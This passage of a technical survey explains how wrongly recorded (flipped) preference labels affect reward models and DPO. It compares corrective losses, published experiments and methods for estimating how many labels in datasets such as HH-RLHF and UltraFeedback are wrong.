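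If Ma is right, the chance that people look at the third result depends on the first two, so position alone does not determine the error rates. The error rates would also change when the engine improves, because people would have more reason to trust the top result. Slopes and constants from an old ranker could then be wrong for a new one. People would also stop sooner with a better ranker, leaving fewer observations of lower results for detecting its mistakes.

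## Flipped preference labels: training language models on wrong comparisons

Clicks are a by-product of searching. Developers training a language model more often ask raters directly which of two answers, A and B, is better. Researchers call a wrongly recorded comparison a flipped label, and most of their work assumes a single flip rate ε for all comparisons.

Developers train a reward model by adjusting its scores so that the recorded winners become probable under the Bradley-Terry model. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the language model to write answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, measures an answer's reward by how much more probable training has made that answer:

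reward difference = β × log( [π(A) / π0(A)] / [π(B) / π0(B)] )

Here π0 is the probability that the original language model writes the answer, π is the probability after training, and β controls how far the trained model may move from the original. With β = 1, a predicted preference of 0.90 for A means that training has multiplied the odds of writing A instead of B by nine. If 10% of labels flip and the prediction drops to 0.82, training multiplies the odds by only 4.6.

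Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) already allowed for wrong labels in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper that introduced the modern form of the method. They trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using people's comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. In fitting the reward model, they assumed a 10% chance that the rater answered at random. This is equivalent to a flip rate of 5%, so the predicted probability of either answer could never exceed 0.95. They reasoned that people make some mistakes however different the two clips are, whereas in a plain Bradley-Terry model the chance of a mistake shrinks to zero as the difference in reward grows. They chose the 10% figure rather than estimating it from the data.

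### Four losses

Training minimizes a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the labels. Let w be the probability that the model gives to the recorded winner. Four common losses for a single label are:

plain loss: −log w

label smoothing: −(1 − ε) log w − ε log(1 − w)

flip likelihood: −log[(1 − ε)w + ε(1 − w)]

robust DPO: [−(1 − ε) log w + ε log(1 − w)] / (1 − 2ε)

The plain loss treats every label as correct. Label smoothing, which Mitchell proposed for DPO in 2023 as conservative DPO, gives most of each label's weight to the recorded winner and the rest to the loser. The flip likelihood is the job-change estimator with a logit curve and a single error rate, except that the developer supplies the rate. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) introduced the last loss, which subtracts part of the loss for the reversed label.

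To see what each loss recovers, suppose that unlimited raters compare the same two answers, 90% of them prefer A, and 10% of the labels flip. Then 82% of the labels name A. Let s be the model's probability for A. Averaged over all the labels, every loss except the flip likelihood takes the form

−a log s − (1 − a) log(1 − s)

which is smallest at s = a. The plain loss has a = 0.82. For label smoothing, the 82% of labels that name A each count as 0.9 of a vote for A, and the other 18% each count as 0.1 of a vote:

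a = 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756

Robust DPO subtracts the second term and rescales:

a = (0.82 × 0.9 − 0.18 × 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.90

The flip likelihood is smallest when the predicted recorded share, 0.1 + 0.8s, equals 0.82, so s is again 0.90.

| Loss | Estimated preference for A | Estimated reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.82 | 1.52 |
| Label smoothing | 0.756 | 1.13 |
| Flip likelihood | 0.90 | 2.20 |
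| Robust DPO | 0.90 | 2.20 |

Label smoothing lands further from the truth than no correction, because it adds a second round of flips to labels that already contain one. All four losses still rank A above B. A developer can offset some of the shrinkage in DPO by choosing a smaller β, which lets the model move further for the same reward difference. But this rescales all reward differences by the same factor, so it cannot undo the uneven shrinkage.

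The calculation treats one pair in isolation, but a reward model has to fit many pairs at once, and flipped labels usually rule out an exact fit. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the plain loss then finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the recorded preferences, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. In the earlier example, A, B and C have rewards one unit apart and 10% of labels are flipped. If each pair appears equally often, the plain loss estimates each one-unit gap as 0.74. It would estimate 0.78 if raters compared only neighbouring answers and 0.71 if they compared only A with C. The inferred strength of a preference therefore depends on which pairs raters compare, even when their tastes and the flip rate stay the same.

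### Why the flip likelihood counts as biased

Chowdhury and colleagues call both label smoothing and the flip likelihood biased, meaning that flips change the average value of the loss. The flip likelihood still gives the right answer of 0.90, because a change in the average value of the loss need not change where the loss is smallest.

Suppose 10% of labels are flipped, the rater truly chose A, and the model gives A a probability of 0.90. With a correct label, the plain loss is 0.105. The flip likelihood gives a loss of 0.198 if the label is correct and 1.715 if it has flipped. Its average is 0.350, more than three times the plain loss on clean data. Robust DPO gives −0.169 for a correct label and 2.577 for a flipped one, which average to 0.105. This average equals the plain loss on clean data for any probability the model might give.

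Only the location of the loss's minimum matters for estimating a preference. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, prove that the flip likelihood has its minimum at the same place as the plain loss on clean data, provided that the flip rates are right. The model must also be flexible enough to represent the true preferences. If it is too simple, its fit is a compromise between pairs. Robust DPO then reaches the same compromise as plain training on clean labels, while the flip likelihood may reach a different one. This is an advantage of robust DPO's unbiased loss, though probably a small one for large networks, which can represent complicated preferences.

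### When each pair has only one label

A typical preference dataset has one label per pair, so labelling errors can't average out within a pair. A small model still has to learn patterns that hold across many pairs, but a large network trained on the data several times can memorise individual labels, including the wrong ones. When that happens, the four losses behave very differently.

The table shows how strongly a single label pushes the model toward the recorded winner when ε is 10%, measured by the slope of the loss with respect to the reward difference.

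| Model's probability for the recorded winner | Plain | Label smoothing | Flip likelihood | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 1.12 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

Label smoothing raises the recorded winner's probability only until it reaches 0.90, and lowers it beyond that point. A network that memorises a wrong label will therefore overrate the worse answer by at most 2.20. The plain loss sets no such limit, because it keeps raising the probability, though more and more weakly. Label smoothing can therefore help a large network, even though it gives the worst result with unlimited data.

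Robust DPO has the opposite weakness. Chowdhury and colleagues show that its push always equals plain DPO's plus ε/(1 − 2ε), so it never fades to zero. The added term is 0.125 here and 2 at a flip rate of 40%. With many labels for similar pairs, pushes in opposite directions balance at the right reward difference. But if the network memorises a single label, the loss keeps falling without a minimum as the reward difference grows.

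With the flip likelihood, a label has almost no effect on training when the model strongly favors the other response. This limits the damage from flipped labels if the model has already learned sensible preferences from other pairs. It also makes an early mistake harder to correct, since the labels that contradict the mistake will have little effect.

### What happens if the flip rate is wrong

All the corrections need a value for ε. With a recorded share of 82%, the flip likelihood and robust DPO estimate the true preference as (0.82 − ε)/(1 − 2ε):

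| Assumed flip rate | Estimated preference for A | Estimated reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.82 | 1.52 |
| 5% | 0.856 | 1.78 |
| 10% (correct) | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 15% | 0.957 | 3.11 |
| 18% or more | 1 | no limit |

Overestimating the flip rate by five percentage points causes a larger error in the reward difference than underestimating it by five. If the assumed rate is above 18%, even unanimous support for A would produce more labels for B than the 18% observed. Both losses then drive the reward difference up without limit. The flip likelihood levels off as the difference grows, so it pushes the difference up less and less, but the robust DPO loss keeps falling. In practice, the resulting difference depends on when training stops.

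Estimates of mild preferences are much less sensitive to an error in the assumed flip rate. If 60% of raters prefer A and 58% of the labels name A, assuming a flip rate of 15% gives an estimate of 61%. Assuming the wrong flip rate therefore changes the estimated relative strength of preferences as well as their overall scale.

The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 5% to 20% as the range of flip rates that covers most real annotation. For the pair above, that range is consistent with any preference from 0.856 to an infinitely strong one. The range is a useful starting point for experiments, but it is far too wide for a developer to work out how strongly people prefer A.

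### How many more labels flips require

Chowdhury and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the parameters estimated by robust DPO can be from the true ones. With n comparisons and k parameters, the error is at most roughly

constant × 1/(1 − 2ε) × √(k/n)

To keep this limit the same, a developer needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as with clean data. This is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20%, 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. More labels can therefore make up for flips, but the number needed rises steeply as the flip rate approaches 50%.

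The result applies most directly to a simple language model in which the logarithm of an answer's probability is a linear function of fixed features. The original model must also produce answers varied enough to reveal the effect of every feature. For a neural network, the limit contains another term that does not shrink to zero as the data grow.

The proof assumes that the developer knows ε. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues recommend tuning it on held-out data. On real dialogue data they tried 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and chose 10% because the model then gave the recorded winner the higher reward most often. This is a reasonable way to choose a training setting, but it doesn't reliably measure the error rate. This kind of accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher reward, and with unlimited data the losses above rank two answers the same way at any assumed rate below one half.

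### The robust DPO experiments

In the main experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to complete film reviews positively. An existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so they knew which of two reviews was better. They kept only pairs with a clear difference, selected 10,000 of them for training, and flipped 40% of the labels at random. They tested both DPO and the older method of reinforcement learning with a reward model. The table shows the classifier's average score for the finished reviews.

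| Labels and loss | DPO | Reward model and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, plain loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped, plain loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flipped, label smoothing | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flipped, robust loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The setting suits the robust loss because the better review always wins in the clean data, so the true preference is 1 and an unlimited push in the right direction does no harm. By the formulas above, the plain loss should estimate the preference as 0.60 and label smoothing as 0.52, barely better than chance. This explains why label smoothing did worse than the plain loss in DPO. It did better with a separate reward model, perhaps because shrinking the rewards does not change which review scores highest. The experiment left out the flip likelihood, which would have been the natural comparison.

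In the dialogue experiment, nobody knew the real flip rate. Other language models judged the answers. Compared with the starting model, robust DPO improved GPT-2 Large's win rate against the dataset's preferred answers by 24.3%, the plain loss by 22.2% and label smoothing by 18.3%. For Llama-2-7B, the improvements were 51.2%, 45.8% and 39.2%. The comparison is not quite fair to label smoothing, because Chowdhury and colleagues chose the 10% rate for its effect on robust DPO.

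### Newer comparisons with random flips

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) compares the flip likelihood with its own method in simulations where a few known features determine people's preferences. Its method gives each pair a weight between 1 (trust the label) and 0 (reverse it), and lowers the weight only when the model contradicts the label. Relative error is the distance between the estimated and true coefficients, divided by the size of the true ones. The angle between the two, in radians, measures how well the estimate captures the features' relative importance. Results with flips are averages over flip rates from 10% to 40%.

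| Method | Relative error, no flips | Relative error, random flips | Angle, random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 0.162 | 0.632 | 0.383 |
| Robust loss | 0.445 | 0.406 | 0.383 |
| Flip likelihood | 0.311 | 0.385 | 0.374 |
| Weight for each pair | 0.178 | 0.381 | 0.378 |

The corrections greatly reduced the relative error but hardly changed the angle, so they mainly restored the scale, as in the Irish job data. A developer who only wants to know which features matter most would gain almost nothing from them. If the labels are clean, assuming flips roughly doubles or triples the error. Luo and colleagues also tuned every method on clean data, which a developer with flipped labels seldom has.

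They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset originally labeled by a language model. They flipped up to 30% of the labels and supplied the exact rate to label smoothing and robust DPO. They used a separate reward model to compare each trained model's answers with those of a model trained by plain DPO on the unflipped labels, so a win rate of 50% means the flips did no harm.

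| Method | No flips added | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Weight for each pair | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Robust DPO undid most of the damage when 10% of the labels were flipped and about a third of it when 30% were. Label smoothing made results worse at every flip rate, as predicted by the calculation for unlimited data. Any benefit from limiting memorisation was evidently too small to show after two passes through the data.

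*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compares the model's support for each label with its support for labels in general. It uses this comparison to treat each pair as a mixture of a correct label, a flipped label and a tie. It then trains the model partly on the recorded label, partly on the reversed one, and partly toward no preference.

The two methods that adjust individual pairs look immune to flips, but probably not because they find the wrong labels. At flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, the share of PLC-DPO's correction that fell on flipped pairs matched the flip rate, as it would if the method had chosen pairs at random. The method of Luo and colleagues put 43% of its correction on flipped pairs at the 20% rate, yet the resulting model was no better. Both methods also beat plain DPO when no labels had been flipped. Part of the gain may come from correcting errors in the original labels,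 or from training less on uncertain pairs in a way that the judge happens to reward.

Cho and colleagues also compared methods on datasets without added flips. Label smoothing did worse than plain DPO in 18 of 21 combinations of model and benchmark. Across a larger set of 57 combinations, PLC-DPO had an average win rate of 60.5% against plain DPO, and the next-best method had 55.5%.

### Flip rates that vary from pair to pair

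Raters probably make more mistakes on long or confusing answers, so Xu and colleagues let the flip rate ε differ between pairs. A logistic regression predicts ε from the lengths of the answers, how improbable they are under the language model, and the size of the difference between the rewards it assigns them. Training alternates between the regression and the language model, using the flip likelihood with each pair's own ε. If the predicted ε is above one half, the language model learns from the reversed label.

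To test the method, they simulated flips that depended on the same kinds of features, but gave it only the lengths so that it could not match the simulation exactly. They trained Pythia-1B, another small model, on UltraFeedback. With no added flips, plain DPO ranked 68% of clean test pairs correctly. With 40% of the labels flipped, plain DPO fell to 52%, while label smoothing scored 54%, robust DPO 48% and the new method 71%.

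This is a large difference, and the design of the simulation explains much of it. Flips occurred only in pairs whose simulated flip rate exceeded 80%, so in some kinds of pairs nearly every label was wrong. A correction that assumes a single flip rate for all pairs cannot fix these labels. If 85% of the labels for such pairs mark the worse answer as preferred, the correction raises the estimated share of raters who prefer it above 85%. A method that can recognise these pairs by their length has a comparatively easy task.

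Outside a simulation, people might really prefer the worse-rated answer in those pairs, for example because they find the other one too long, and the data would look the same as if the labels had been flipped. Xu and colleagues prove that their regression finds the correct flip rates if the language model already predicts the true preferences, but such a model would not need the correction. In practice, the method relies on the language model learning sensible general preferences early in training, before it fits the wrong labels.

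The ranking of the simpler methods is also less clear here. Label smoothing had a higher win rate against the starting model than robust DPO at every flip rate on UltraFeedback. With 20% of labels flipped, the rates were 66% and 55%. Luo and colleagues found the reverse with random flips. A model can also have a high win rate without having learned the preferences. With 40% of labels flipped, plain DPO ranked test pairs hardly better than chance but still beat the starting model 64% of the time, compared with 67% when no flips were added.

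Luo and colleagues tested flips that depended on a feature unrelated to true preferences. The angle rose to 0.591 for the plain loss and 0.592 for the robust loss, compared with 0.566 for their own method. As with food stamps, a correction that assumes a single error rate cannot remove this kind of bias.

Reward models trained on ratings of single answers have similar problems. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, reduced such ratings to good or bad and flipped some of them at rates that varied by answer. The plain loss had the largest squared error on all three datasets. A correction that used one set of error rates for all answers, the counterpart of the flip likelihood, gave only 15% to 23% as much improvement as their best method. That method matches labels to the model's predictions for similar answers and leaves out the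 labels that match worst. It works best when the share left out is close to the flip rate, so users still need to know that rate.

The language models improved less than the reward models used to train them. For Qwen2.5-7B, the new method cut the reward model's squared error by 24%. After reinforcement learning, the language model's scores on three safety tests rose from 0.727 to 0.745, 0.217 to 0.268, and 0.658 to 0.684.

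### Why chance in choices is not a flip

Suppose again that 90% of raters prefer A and 10% of labels are flipped. A label for B may mean that the rater chose B and the choice was recorded correctly, which has a probability of 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, or that the rater chose A and the label was flipped, which has a probability of 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. Half of the labels for B are therefore correct, and reversing them all would make it look as if every rater preferred A.

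Luo and colleagues prove that when each comparison has only one label, finding every flip requires reward differences on the order of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, even if the rewards are known perfectly. For 20,000 comparisons this is about 10, a difference at which 99.995% of raters agree.

Randomness in raters' choices and flipped labels do leave different patterns across many pairs, and as with job changes, the difference is clearest when one option is much better. At a reward difference of 5, raters choose the worse answer only 0.7% of the time, but with a 10% flip rate it is recorded as their choice 10.5% of the time. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of tests for learning from comparisons, simulates raters with one setting for how random their choices are and another for the probability that the answer is flipped afterwards.

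*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) shows how easily the two can look alike. It examines how much a language model's answers improve as the number of comparisons grows. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for people and labelled 300,000 pairs of answers in two ways. In the noiseless version, the answer with the higher reward always won. In the noisy version, the winner was drawn at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones.

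None of those differences is a recording error. The noisy labels match the plain loss's assumptions exactly, and with unlimited data it would recover the true reward differences from them. From the noiseless labels, it could learn only which answer is better. In both versions, the best achievable improvement grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99% of the variation with noiseless labels and 95% with noisy ones. The study shows that the growth pattern holds when choices vary by ordinary chance, but it did not test flipped labels.

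A developer who mistook the 33.6% for a flip rate would overcorrect. If 60% of raters prefer A and every label is correct, the flip likelihood and robust DPO would estimate the share who prefer A as (0.60 − 0.336)/0.328, or 80%. They would treat any majority above 66.4% as unanimous.

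## How many preference labels are wrong

Developers need to know the fraction of labels that are flipped in order to correct for them, but preference datasets don't include it. In May 2026, Pan and colleagues published estimates of this fraction for five public datasets.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Samples | Flagged as possibly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
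| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

HH-RLHF contains comparisons of an AI assistant's answers that the AI company Anthropic collected. SHP infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments.

The flags come from Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding wrong labels. Cleanlab needs a model that predicts each label without having seen it, which usually means training on one part of the data and predicting the rest. For each kind of label, Cleanlab averages the probability the model gives that label across the samples that have it. In its basic form, it flags a sample if the model gives the opposite label a probability at least as high as the opposite label's average.

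A flag therefore means that the model gave the recorded label a low probability. The record may be wrong, but the comparison may also have been a close call, or the rater may have unusual taste. Suppose raters split 90–10 on half of all pairs and 60–40 on the other half, and the model predicts these shares correctly. If every record is correct, Cleanlab flags 5% of the labels, all of them minority choices on the 90–10 pairs. If 10% of the labels are flipped, it flags 9%. This total is close to the true error rate, but half of the flagged labels are correct, and Cleanlab misses every flip on the 60–40 pairs.

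The share of labels flagged also depends on how good the model is. A model that has learned nothing gives almost the same probability to every sample, and Cleanlab then flags about half of them. So the 48% for SHP may mean only that votes on Reddit comments are hard to predict.

The figure for HH-RLHF may also count correct records as errors. Pan and colleagues label single responses as good or bad, and 321,600 is exactly twice the number of comparisons in the dataset's training set. This suggests that they counted each winner as good and each loser as bad. But a good response can lose to a better one. If response quality were uniformly distributed, the better response in each pair always won and every record was correct, Cleanlab would still flag 11% of responses, even with a model that ranked them perfectly.

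Low figures don't prove that the labels are accurate either. A language model that always preferred longer answers would produce very predictable labels, so Cleanlab would flag few of them. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the PKU-SafeRLHF labels record how severe the harm in a response is, which is probably easier to predict than which of two answers people prefer.

Other researchers have compared labels with the preferences predicted by a trained model. *RLTHF* (2025), which proposes a way to direct human labelling to the hardest cases, found that its model's predictions differed from 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR, a dataset of comparisons between summaries. Some of these differences may be the model's errors rather than wrong labels.

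*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that people's labels contradicted the programmed reward in 60% and 55% of comparisons in two datasets about a simulated robot hand, and calls the labels exceptionally noisy. But random labels would contradict the reward only half the time. The raters may have judged the movements by something the reward does not measure, in which case the labels could be accurate records of a different preference.

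### Flip rates from single labels

*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (November 2026) estimates a flip rate from 3,504 votes on 2,953 comparisons, most of which have only one vote. Experts looked at diagrams of the electron energies in two crystals and chose the crystal with the flatter band, a feature linked to unusual magnetism and superconductivity. A neural network gives each crystal a reward, and the formula behind the flip likelihood turns these rewards into the probability of each recorded vote, using a scale s to convert reward differences into log-odds. The error rate can be estimated from many labels together, even though it is impossible to tell from a single label whether it is wrong. As with job changes, most of the evidence comes from comparisons with a clear winner.

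The network fits its training comparisons almost perfectly, including the wrong labels, so a flip rate estimated from those comparisons would be too low. The researchers therefore divided the comparisons into five parts, trained the network on four and estimated the flip rate on the fifth, repeating this for each part. They also re-estimated s on the held-out comparisons, because an overconfident network would otherwise make ordinary randomness in the experts' choices look like flips. They replaced the log-likelihood with a score that is less sensitive to very improbable labels, and used a prior distribution that favours low flip rates.

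To test the method, they used a numerical score for flatness to label 2,714 comparisons, then reversed some of the labels at random. They ranked the labels by how likely each was to be wrong and checked as many from the top of the list as the estimated flip rate implied.

| Labels reversed | Estimated flip rate | Reversed labels among the most suspect ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | – |
| 5% | 3.5% | 33% |
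| 10% | 9.5% | 34% |
| 20% | 27.8% | 38% |

The 95% interval contained the true rate in the last three cases. The estimates are good enough to distinguish a few flips from many, but not always good enough to correct the preferences. Correcting for a flip rate of 27.8% when the true rate is 20% would turn a preference of 90% into an impossible 104%. The method is much better at estimating how many labels are wrong than at finding which ones, since about two-thirds of the most suspect labels were correct.

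The test is easier than the real task in that the flatness score always ranks a given pair of crystals the same way, so every surprising label came from either a flip or a failure of the network. Experts' choices also vary by chance, and the test does not show how well the method separates this variation from flips.

The estimate for the experts' own votes was 5.0%, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 9.2%. The interval leaves out uncertainty about the rewards, which can change the estimate a great deal. The researchers repeated the calculation with a cruder measure of reward differences, which developers use when they train image generators on preferences. The estimate for the same votes rose to 20%. In the test with no reversed labels, the cruder measure gave 21%. Errors in the inferred rewards make correct labels look unlikely, so the method counts them as reversed.

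The method also assumes that the flip rate is the same for every comparison. *CleanRM* (2026) instead lets both error rates vary from sample to sample. Each sample then has one label but two unknown rates, far too many to learn from the labels alone. *CleanRM* also uses a few clean labels as validation data.

### Estimates from Hölder-DPO

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, estimated that about 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong. Their method, Hölder-DPO, trains a language model with a loss that almost ignores labels the model finds very improbable. If w is the probability that the model gives to the recorded winner, the loss for one label is

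−(1 + γ)w^γ + γw^(1+γ)

where γ is a setting, usually 2. After training, the estimated share of wrong labels simplifies to

1 − (average of w) × (average of w^γ) / (average of w^(1+γ))

If the model gives every correct label a probability of 1 and every wrong label a probability of 0, all three averages equal the share of correct labels. The formula then returns the share of wrong labels.

This works only if true preferences are close to unanimous. Fujisawa and colleagues state a similar assumption, that a model that matches the true preferences would give flipped labels almost no probability. Suppose 90% of raters prefer A and every record is correct. With γ at 2, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 1, so with unlimited data the method would estimate that 10% of the labels are wrong. If raters split 60–40, it would estimate an error rate of 40%.

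Fujisawa and colleagues tested the method with Chowdhury and colleagues' film-review experiment, which satisfies the assumption because the better review always wins in the clean data. The estimates were accurate up to a flip rate of 20% and then levelled off. With 40% of the labels flipped, the estimate depended heavily on γ.

| γ | Estimated share of wrong labels | Flagged labels that were really flipped |
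|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 64% |
| 2 | 24% | 93% |
| 4 | 31% | 89% |
| 6 | 41% | 83% |
| 8 | 44% | 79% |

With γ at 2, nearly all the flagged labels were wrong, but the method found only 55% of the flips. Choosing γ to get the right estimate would require already knowing the flip rate. The estimates were nearly perfect in a second test, on dialogues in which GPT-4 had rewritten the poorer answers.

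The 25% estimate for HH-RLHF could therefore be too low, since a flip rate of 40% in the film test produced almost the same estimate. It could also be too high, because raters of real dialogues often disagree and the method can count minority choices as errors. When the researchers read some of the suspect examples, they found many in which both responses gave information in reply to a harmful request that an assistant should refuse. The label for such a pair may correctly record the rater's choice even though neither response is acceptable.

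A later method can have the opposite bias. *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Matsubara, 2026) shows that the method underestimates the share of wrong records when those records look plausible under the model. By the paper's formula with γ = 2, a flip rate of 20% would be estimated as 17.5% if raters split 90–10 and as only 3% if they split 60–40, even if the model matched the true preferences.

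The estimates differ partly because each method makes different assumptions.

| Source | Main assumption | What else can raise the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | The model predicts true labels well | Minority choices, good answers that lost to better ones |
| *RLTHF* | The model's preferences are correct | Any preference the model does not share |
| *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* | One flip rate, logistic choices, accurate rewards | Errors in the inferred rewards |
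| Fujisawa and colleagues | True preferences are nearly unanimous | Minority choices |

### Several labels for the same pair

Asking several raters about each pair may not show how many labels are wrong. Suppose any two raters' labels agree 73% of the time. This would happen if all raters shared the same firm preference on every pair and 16% of labels were flipped, because 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73. It would also happen if no labels were flipped and raters split 84–16 on every pair, or if 10% were flipped and raters split 92.5–7.5. Even asking ten raters about each pair would not distinguish these cases, because in all three each label matches the favourite with a probability of 0.84.

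Agreement between raters does put an upper limit on the flip rate. Independent flips at a rate of 16% would already account for all the disagreement, so the rate can't be higher if the raters are equally reliable and most records are correct. In the materials study, ten experts also judged the same 200 pairs of crystals. Two experts agreed on 86.5% of the pairs on average, which limits the flip rate to about 7%. If the other votes were equally reliable, this limit supports the estimate of 5% over the cruder measure's 20%, because agreement could not exceed 68% at a 20% flip rate.

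Lopsided pairs lower the limit further. If 99 of 100 raters choose A on some pair, the flip rate for that pair can't be much above 1%. Many labels for a few very easy pairs would therefore reveal more about flips than the same number spread over difficult pairs. But the limit applies to other pairs only if the flip rate is the same for every pair.

Raters may also have different error rates. Suppose each pair has one correct answer. The unknowns are then each rater's α0 and α1, and the share of pairs for which A is correct. Two raters can produce four patterns of labels (AA, AB, BA and BB), whose shares add up to 1, so the data supply three independent numbers.

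| Raters per pair | Unknowns | Independent facts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

With three raters there are just enough facts, and with four there are enough left over to test the model.

Dawid and Skene proposed this model in 1979 for clinicians who classify the same patients. If π is the share of pairs for which A is correct, the probability of a pattern of labels is

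π × product over raters of P(label | A correct) + (1 − π) × product over raters of P(label | B correct)

The algorithm is expectation-maximization again. It might start by treating the majority vote on each pair as the truth and calculating how often each rater disagrees with it. It then revises the probable truth for each pair, giving more weight to the reliable raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

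The role of the third rater is easiest to see when each rater has a single flip rate. For any two raters,

2 × agreement − 1 = (1 − 2ε1) × (1 − 2ε2)

Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 86% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 77%, and 2 and 3 on 74%. The three products are then 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. Multiplying the two that involve rater 1 and dividing by the other gives

(1 − 2ε1)² = 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81

so rater 1 has a flip rate of 5%. The same calculation gives 10% for rater 2 and 20% for rater 3. With only two raters, the analyst would know the product 0.72 but not how to divide it between them. As before, ruling out the mirror-image solution requires raters who are right more often than wrong.

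Hu generalised this result in 2008 to more than two options and to a third observation that need not be a label. This observation can be anything related to the true choice but not to the labelling errors, such as which answer the person goes on to use. The analyst makes a table of the share of all cases that have each combination of the first two labels, and a second table of the share that have each combination and also a particular value of the third observation. Multiplying the second table by the inverse of the first removes the second rater's errors from the calculation. The eigenvectors of the resulting matrix, each scaled to sum to 1, are the columns of the first rater's misclassification matrix.

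The eigenvectors have no particular order, so the analyst still has to exclude relabelled solutions, as with occupations. The first table must also be invertible, and the third observation must have a different probability for each true choice. Both methods assume that errors in different labels are independent given the true choice.

### Hard pairs and different tastes

That assumption fails when some pairs are hard for everyone. Suppose each rater mislabels 2% of easy pairs and 40% of hard ones, and half of the pairs are hard. The average error rate is 21%. Two raters agree on 96% of easy pairs and 52% of hard ones, or 74% overall. Fitting a model with independent errors to that agreement rate would give an error rate of only 15%, because shared mistakes count as evidence of accuracy. If the correct label is A as often as B, adding a third rater with the same error rates would not expose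 the mistake, since the model would still fit every pattern of the three raters' labels exactly.

It is hard to tell whether the ten experts in the materials study found the same comparisons difficult or shared a taste that differed from the numerical flatness score. If each expert had followed the score and made independent errors, two experts with error rates e1 and e2 would disagree on a share e1(1 − e2) + e2(1 − e1) of pairs. Disagreement was lower than this for 44 of the 45 pairs of experts. Simulations in which experts found some comparisons hard but never tended to disagree with the score still produced a count at least as extreme 4% to 9% of the time.

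The size of the gap gave stronger evidence. With comparisons grouped by how clearly the score separated the two crystals, independent errors would have produced 7.5 percentage points more disagreement than the researchers observed. In 400 simulation runs, shared difficulty alone produced an average gap of 3.6 points and never one as large as 7.5. On six comparisons, at least eight experts expressed a preference and at least 80% of them chose against the score. The simulations produced fewer than one such comparison on average.

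This is good evidence that the experts shared a criterion that the score does not capture. About 21% of the votes collected with the training labels contradicted the score, four times the estimated flip rate. An analyst who treated the score as correct would have mistaken most of this disagreement for errors.

Raters can also differ in what they value. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Suppose two raters care about information and agree on 95% of pairs, while a third cares about support and agrees with each of them on 70%. The Dawid-Skene calculation gives the first two a flip rate of 3% and the third a flip rate of 29%, even if every record is correct. If two more raters like the third were added, the three of them would form a majority, and the model would assign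 the high error rates to the first two.

Many datasets do not allow even this much analysis. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that they typically contain only the prompt, the responses and the label. Without knowing who labelled each pair, an analyst can't tell a careless rater from one with consistent but unusual tastes. The standard method treats disagreement as noise around one fixed preference, but the paper suggests that changes in the raters' state may also explain some of the labels.

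### The same annotator on similar prompts

Asking the same person again can help, because a firm but unusual preference should produce the same answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find similar prompts that the same annotator had scored in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, where people give scores from 0 to 100. They counted scores that differed by at least 15 points as inconsistent, and found this in 20% of 683 cases in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms.

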